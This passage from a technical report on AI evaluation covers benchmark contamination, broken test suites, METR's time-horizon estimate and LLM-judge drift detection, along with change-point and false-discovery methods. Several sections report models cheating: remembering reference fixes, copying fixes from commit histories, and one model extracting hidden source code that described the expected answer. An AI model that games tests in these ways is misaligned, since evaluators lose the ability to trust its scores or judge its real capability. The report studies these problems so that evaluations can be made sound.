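GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the six-month rise. In one task, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks.

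Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't specify, a model that has never seen the task fails even when its code is otherwise correct, while a model that remembers the reference fix passes. Gains near the top of this benchmark's scale may reflect memorization more than coding ability.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

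A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. The model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second. Some of these have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, but only 4.1% or 9.4% of the benchmark has that fault, depending on the review. The model probably passed other broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Because the errors can raise or lower a score, subtracting a constant would not correct it.

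Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories instead of solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

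| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) derives a doubling time of around five months, which would make this gap nearly two years of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

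Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

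A change in the cheating rate can therefore shift the score series even when capability has not changed. Under METR's usual rule, a model that starts to cheat on tasks it could solve appears less capable. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a revised prompt could create a change point. A team should chart the cheating rate separately and report the score under both rules.

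### Dating an acceleration afterwards

Combining many benchmarks makes a fault in any one of them matter less. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Epoch AI, fit

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of *C*ₘ, on which GPT-5 has 150 points.

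Epoch AI used the index to look for an acceleration in past scores. It took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted their scores with two straight lines that meet at a date κ. This is the change-of-slope model described earlier for the gap between proxy and target. Of 5,000 candidate dates for κ, April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared error, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

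Epoch compared this bent line with a single straight line using AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better, and the bent line had the lower value on both (AIC 43.6 against 48.8, BIC 47.0 against 50.4). It also had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. But both measures count κ, the date of the bend, as one ordinary parameter, which probably understates the flexibility gained by trying 5,000 dates.

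The date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024. The interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons put the acceleration in October 2024. Epoch had also not yet compared the two-slope fit with a smooth curve, which would have no breakpoint.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes that comparison. It fits eight curves to the earlier data for each of four capability measures and checks how well each curve predicts the next six months. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models fit best. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. A single straight line fit the fourth measure best, but that measure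 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The first reasoning models came out on September 12, 2024, just outside the earlier interval for κ. The interval may have missed that date because reasoning models brought a jump in scores as well as a steeper slope. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores.

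The index can also accelerate more than the capability it is meant to measure. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. Ho and colleagues' data also include SWE-bench Verified, which is a flawed benchmark.

### One point per release

Epoch had 20 months of later data when it dated the break. Detecting a break as it happens is harder, because the series gains a point only when a model sets a record. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records, about one every 53 days. A team that tracks one service daily gets 53 readings in 53 days.

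The scores of these 13 models have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around their trend line. The table gives estimates of how long a test for a change in slope would take to reach four standard errors. The estimates allow for error in the fitted trend and assume that records keep coming at the same rate.

| Increase in the rate of progress | Records needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 months |
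| 50% | 6 | 10 months |
| 25% | 13 | almost 2 years |

Epoch AI is more optimistic, reporting that in simulations it reliably detected a two-fold speedup within two to three months. The simulations assumed a single sharp break, and Epoch acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. At the recent pace, only one or two new records would appear in two to three months.

A lower threshold would shorten the delay. With about seven observations a year, the ARL of 931 used for daily scores would mean one false alarm in 135 years. An ARL of 50 would still mean only one in about seven years.

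Past scores can also change, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in the analysis of data to December 2025 and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition, a revision almost as large as the usual scatter. The team should recompute the whole series with each edition instead of appending new scores to old ones.

A slowdown is even harder to detect than an acceleration. If progress stops, no model sets a record, so a test that updates only at records will never raise an alarm. The team would have to monitor the time since the last record or include every major release.

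## Finding out what changed after an alarm

When a judge's scores fall, either the model's answers have gotten worse or the judge has started to grade them differently. The judge is usually another company's language model, so it can change without notice in the ways described earlier. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a healthy model or dismiss a real decline.

### The model or the judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two using anchors, a fixed set of old answers that people have graded. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a random anchor.

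Suppose the judge gives live answers an average of 80 points and the anchors an average of 82. If the model's answers get worse by 3 points, the live average falls to 77 and the anchors stay at 82, because they are stored text that doesn't change with the model. If the judge becomes 3 points stricter instead, the live average also falls to 77, but the anchors fall to 79. Apart from chance, only a change in the judge can move the anchors' scores.

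Two sets of e-processes, the betting tests described earlier, run side by side. The main test bets that live scores have fallen, with a separate game for each combination of topic and grading criterion. The anchor test bets on

*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

where scores run from 0 to 1. Its baseline is the original judge's average *g* over all the anchors, so a judge that was always more generous than people does not trigger an alarm. It bets in both directions, because a judge can become stricter or more lenient.

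A rule with a guard window of *W* items then gives one of three verdicts:

- **None**, if neither test raises an alarm.
- **Judge**, if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test does, or no more than *W* items after it. An anchor alarm on its own also counts.
- **System**, meaning the model or product, if the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not do so within the next *W* items.

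If each test has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, then when only the model has changed, the verdict will be "judge" at most 10% of the time, however long the window is.

A stricter judge lowers both series. If the main test raises an alarm more than *W* items before the anchor test does, the rule wrongly attributes the drop to the model. The judge therefore has to score anchors often enough for the anchor test to raise its alarm first, or at most *W* items after the main test. Li showed this with an artificial judge change of a quarter of the scale and a window of 50 items. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 live items, the main test usually raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchor test, and the rule attributed the drop to the model in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. With 200 anchors and one scored for every five live items, the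 rule made this error in none of the runs on the first dataset and five on the second. A team that strengthens its main test therefore also needs to score anchors more often or lengthen the window.

### Results on two judge changes

The two datasets were HelpSteer2, which contains chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts. Each run had 1,200 items, and if there was a change, it came at item 300. Li used 200 anchors and scored one for every five items.

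In the first experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave scores that were higher by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The anchor test detected this in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with median delays of 498 and 555 items, or under three days for a team that scores 200 items a day. The rule never attributed the change to the model, but this was an easy case because the main test detects only drops in scores and the new judge raised them.

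The harder experiment kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when undecided between two. With a 300-item window, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. Shortening the window to 50 items raised the number of wrong verdicts from 10 to 29. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR than on HelpSteer2, so the change showed up sooner in the anchors, and all 120 verdicts were correct with the longer window.

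In half of these runs the model's answers had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, because a changed judge invalidates the main alarm. But the model may have become worse too, so the team must then repeat the main test with a judge it trusts.

Li also ran two older tests on the same anchor scores. One was a *z*-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every anchor. The other was a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold calibrated on 60 change-free runs. Each cell lists the HelpSteer2 result first and the TL;DR result second.

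| Test | False alarms in change-free runs | New judge model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling *z*-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The *z*-test raised an alarm in every run with a judge change, but 16 of the 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 came before the change. Page–Hinkley kept its false alarms within the 10% limit, but on HelpSteer2 it detected the new judge model no more often than it raised false alarms, so it had practically no power. The e-process figure for that change is 97%, lower than the 60 out of 60 above, probably because two of those alarms came before the change.

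The change came early in all of these runs, which favours the e-process. Li's anchor test never restarts, so a long stretch without a change would make it slower to detect a later one, as with any single betting game. If its bets average over the whole record, a rough calculation suggests that a change after 3,000 items would take more than twice as long to detect as one after 300.

The evidence is also narrow, because every judge came from Google's Gemini family and Li assembled the streams from stored scores, creating the model's decline by drawing answers that the strong judge had marked low. The anchor test pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect a judge that had changed only on code, for example. If people's standards change, the frozen human grades become outdated. A judge that matches the new standards would then appear to have drifted, so someone has to regrade the anchors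 from time to time.

### Repairing a changed judge

Li's test follows the judge's average, which can stay level while the judge becomes useless. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| What changes | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
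| The zero point | Every score moves the same way and the order stays the same | Calibrate the new scores to the old scale |
| The order | Some pairs of items swap places | Score the old items again with the new judge |
| The resolution | Many different items get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Calibration cannot correct for a change in how the judge ranks items. If two items had the same score under the old judge but have different scores under the new one, no formula applied to the old scores can reproduce the new scores.

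The new Qwen judge mainly showed the first kind of change, scoring proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Even so, 37% of the proposals in its top 30% were different, though chance variation between scorings may explain part of that. The new Mistral judge lost its resolution and gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone reading its comments would not have noticed the problem. The same judge still distinguished good work from bad on code reviews, so a team has to test a new judge on the kind of material the team uses.

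Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 scored anchors are enough to tell which kind of change has occurred. They chose the rule's cut-offs after seeing much of their data, but the rule then correctly diagnosed the change for two later pairs of judges. They also found that anchors can be misleading. The new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a constructed set of anchors but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, though chance could explain the difference. Anchors drawn at random from past live answers should avoid this problem.

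A newer judge is not necessarily a more accurate one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models in any of nine tests. Nor does a second judge settle the matter. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare nine chatbots on 4,000 conversations with human votes. The rank correlation between a judge's ordering of the chatbots and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The judges also tended to disagree with the human vote on the same conversations, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks. (Each conversation had only one human vote, so some of these shared disagreements may be the voter's mistake.)

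### Many series at once

A team that charts every topic, criterion and model separately can easily have 100 series. If each series has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and the series are independent, at least one false alarm that year is almost certain. With the earlier CUSUM, which has an ARL of 931 days, the 100 charts would raise a false alarm about every nine days.

For e-detectors, the restarted betting games described earlier, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the threshold by 100. In the running example, log wealth grows by about 0.54 a day after the fall, so adding log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the log threshold delays each alarm by eight or nine days.

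The alternative is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported series that have not changed. This suits a team that can tolerate one mistaken topic in a list of 20. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, rank the *K* series by their e-detector values and report the top *r*, where *r* is the largest number for which

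*r*-th highest value ≥ *K* / (α*r*)

Suppose *K*/α is 800,000 and the five highest values are 900,000, 500,000, 300,000, 210,000 and 100,000. The thresholds for *r* = 1 to 5 are 800,000, 400,000, 266,667, 200,000 and 160,000. The fourth series is the last to meet its threshold, so the team reports the top four. Under Bonferroni, the threshold is 800,000 for every series, and the team would report only one.

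Ordinary FDR control conflicts with a finite ARL. A monitor with a finite ARL eventually raises an alarm even if nothing has changed. Every series it then reports is a mistake, so the FDR at that moment is 100%, however long the alarm took. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore allow an FDR of up to α times the expected length of monitoring. A team that wants an FDR of at most 5% over 400 days sets α to 0.05/400, which gives the 800,000 above for 100 series. The team can then report on any day within the 400.

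The simulation used 100 series over 400 observations, with changes of half a standard deviation at observation 101. The table gives the average delay until a rule had identified 80% of the changed series.

| Rule | False alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 series changed | Delay, 50 series changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction | 97% of runs | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
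| FDR control | 3% | 85 | 77 |

FDR control detected changes faster than Bonferroni, especially when many series changed, because each strong result lowers the requirement for the next. SHEREF, a rule from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), was even faster, with delays of 77 and 68, and raised a false alarm in 6% of change-free runs. But it controls the FDR only on dates fixed in advance, and most teams report when an alarm sounds. Another rule with the same limitation produced a false report in 91% of change-free runs.

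The FDR guarantee does not require independent series, as long as each e-detector remains valid when the team can see all the others. The series are often dependent because one judge grades them all. A change in that judge can move every series at once, so a long list of changed topics is a reason to check the anchors first.

### When an average hides a decline

A team could avoid the problem of many series by monitoring only the overall average, but a decline in one topic then becomes hard to detect. Suppose the 200 daily items cover ten topics equally and the pass rate on one topic falls from 80% to 65%. The overall rate falls by only 1.5 points, which CUSUM takes about 34 days to detect. A chart for that topic alone has 20 items a day and a standard error of 8.9 points. It detects the 15-point fall in about seven days, even with a threshold high enough to keep the combined false-alarm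 rate of ten charts at the original level. (The normal approximation is rough with so few items, so the team should set the real threshold by simulation.)

Li found the same pattern. In simulations of a mild decline in one topic, a monitor that pooled the topics missed the decline in all 60 of its runs, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of answers to the strong judge. Separate tests for each topic missed it in nearly all runs at 10%, but detected it in about half at 20% and almost three quarters at 30%.

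Splitting the data by topic is a poor way to detect a decline that affects every topic. The pooled chart takes about nine days to detect a 3-point fall across all topics, while each topic's chart would take over 200 days on average. The first alarm from the ten topic charts would come much sooner, but probably well after the pooled one. Running both kinds of chart makes sense, with the pooled chart counted as an extra series in the correction.

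If the team only needs to know that something has changed, it can add up the evidence from all the series. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that such tests usually raise an alarm sooner when many series change together, because they do not have to identify which ones changed.

### Dating the change

The team next compares the date of the change with the log of updates. In the ten-day example, CUSUM's last zero correctly dated the change to day 4, but the team also needs to know how far off such an estimate might be.

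Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of plausible dates that works with any detector. For each candidate date *t* they compute two likelihood ratios:

- the strongest evidence that scores had already changed before *t*, over all periods ending the day before *t*
- the strongest evidence that scores were still normal after *t*, over all periods starting on *t*

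They rule out day *t* if the larger of the two reaches 2/(α*r*ₜ), where *r*ₜ is the probability that the detector would have raised no alarm before day *t* if nothing had changed. The team can estimate *r*ₜ by simulation.

For a 95% set in the ten-day example, *r*ₜ is close to 1 and the limit is about 40, or 10.4 points on CUSUM's running sum. The sum was 12.6 on day 9, which rules out a change on day 10. It was 8.5 on day 8, so day 9 remains possible. The good scores on days 1 and 3 are evidence against an early change, but they add up to a net 5.2 points, which is too little to exclude day 1. The 95% set is therefore days 1 to 9, and a longer record would probably have extended it back another three or four days. With a 3-point fall, 200 items a day are enough to detect the change in a week or so, but not to date it to a particular update if the company releases one every few days.

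The 95% guarantee applies only to true alarms. After a false alarm, the change has not happened yet and may never happen, so no set of past dates can contain it. The factor *r*ₜ accounts for the series having to reach day *t* without an alarm. After 645 days of monitoring with an ARL of 931, *r*ₜ is about one half, which doubles the limit and widens the set slightly.

This version requires a known distribution of scores before the change, but not after it. Earlier methods applied only to CUSUM and needed both distributions. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations, the intervals from those earlier methods contained the true date of the change less often than they should have. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) describes a method that needs neither distribution.

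If several updates fall within the set, the team can test the versions directly, provided it still has them. If it runs 20,000 items on the versions before and after an update, each pass rate has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a 3-point difference would be clear. This comparison also shows whether the update caused the fall, which a matching date alone does not.

### Resetting the baseline

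How the team resets the monitor depends on what changed. If the alarm was false, the team sets the running sum back to zero and keeps the baseline. If the judge changed, the team repairs or replaces it, scores a sample of stored answers from before the alarm, and computes a new baseline from those scores. If the model got worse and the team fixes it, the old baseline still applies, though the team may want to check that the fix restored the old pass rate.

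Sometimes the team accepts the lower level, perhaps because the update made the model much cheaper. It then needs a new baseline, and the scores that triggered the alarm are a poor source for one because they tend to understate the new pass rate. CUSUM raises an alarm only when recent scores have been low enough. If the alarm comes *n* days after CUSUM was last at zero, the average shortfall over those days must be at least *k* + *h*/*n*. With the usual settings, the scores average at most 76.6% if the alarm comes after seven days and at most 75.1% if it comes after four, whatever the true rate. In the ten-day example, the seven scores after the fall average 76.4%, although the true rate was 77%.

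A baseline that is too low makes the next fall look smaller than it is. Saha and Ramdas mention corrections for this bias after a CUSUM alarm, and their own method gives valid intervals for the new mean. It is simpler to test a large batch of fresh items after the alarm and set the baseline from those alone.

Each reset also starts a new period in which false alarms can occur, so the total chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave repeated changes in many series as an open problem for the same reason. A team that accepts a small fall at every reset can also go from 80% to 77% to 74% without ever deciding that 74% is good enough. A second chart that always uses the original baseline would show the total decline.

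### Choosing models by the monitored score

The team's own decisions can also make the monitored score misleading. Suppose a team scores 20 checkpoints of a model on 200 items each and releases the one with the highest score. If all 20 are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors, or 5.3 points, too high. If the team uses that score as its baseline, it will see an apparent 5-point fall when it tests the released model on new items, and CUSUM will raise an alarm in about four days even though nothing has changed.

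*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured the gain from such selection. The best and worst checkpoints within a training run typically differed by 3.5 points. But in 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 validation examples gained only 0.01 points on independent test items over keeping the last checkpoint (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing by validation loss was 0.7 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

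They also describe a check that any team can run on its own records. The team splits the items in half, picks the best checkpoint on one half, and measures its lead over the last checkpoint on both halves. The difference between the two leads is the part of the lead that comes from selecting and evaluating on the same items.

More choices make the problem worse. *GeNeX* (2026) notes that each additional checkpoint scored on the validation set raises the chance of picking one that merely suits that set. But the effect can be small. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), searches tried up to 200 configurations of conventional machine-learning models, and validation and test results improved together, with little sign of overfitting. The amount of validation data matters as much as the number of choices. The best of 200 equally good candidates scores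 about 2.7 standard errors too high, which is 7.8 points with 200 items but 0.8 with 20,000.

Fresh items remove this kind of error because a lucky score does not repeat, but they do not remove a bias in the judge. If the judge favours long answers, the checkpoint with the highest score will tend to write long answers on new items too, and its score will stay high. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints is a mild form of the best-of-*n* selection that Gao and colleagues studied. A team that repeats it for every release, then builds the next model on the winner, adds more selection pressure each time, so the target gradually becomes another proxy even though nobody has trained on it directly.

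*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same distinction between new items and new judges. It adds that even an overall score carries information about the test set into development if it repeatedly influences which version is kept or when training stops. Once the monitoring set has influenced such decisions, the paper recommends a final set that plays no part in development.

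A separate set is not always enough. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied automatic searches for a better harness, the code and prompts around a model. Choosing the harness on a separate validation set helped in some of the 16 settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting. On one mathematics benchmark, the search, validation and test sets all had the same flaw in their answer options, so a harness that exploited it scored well on all three. The final set should therefore come from a different source where possible, and people should grade at least a sample of the answers.
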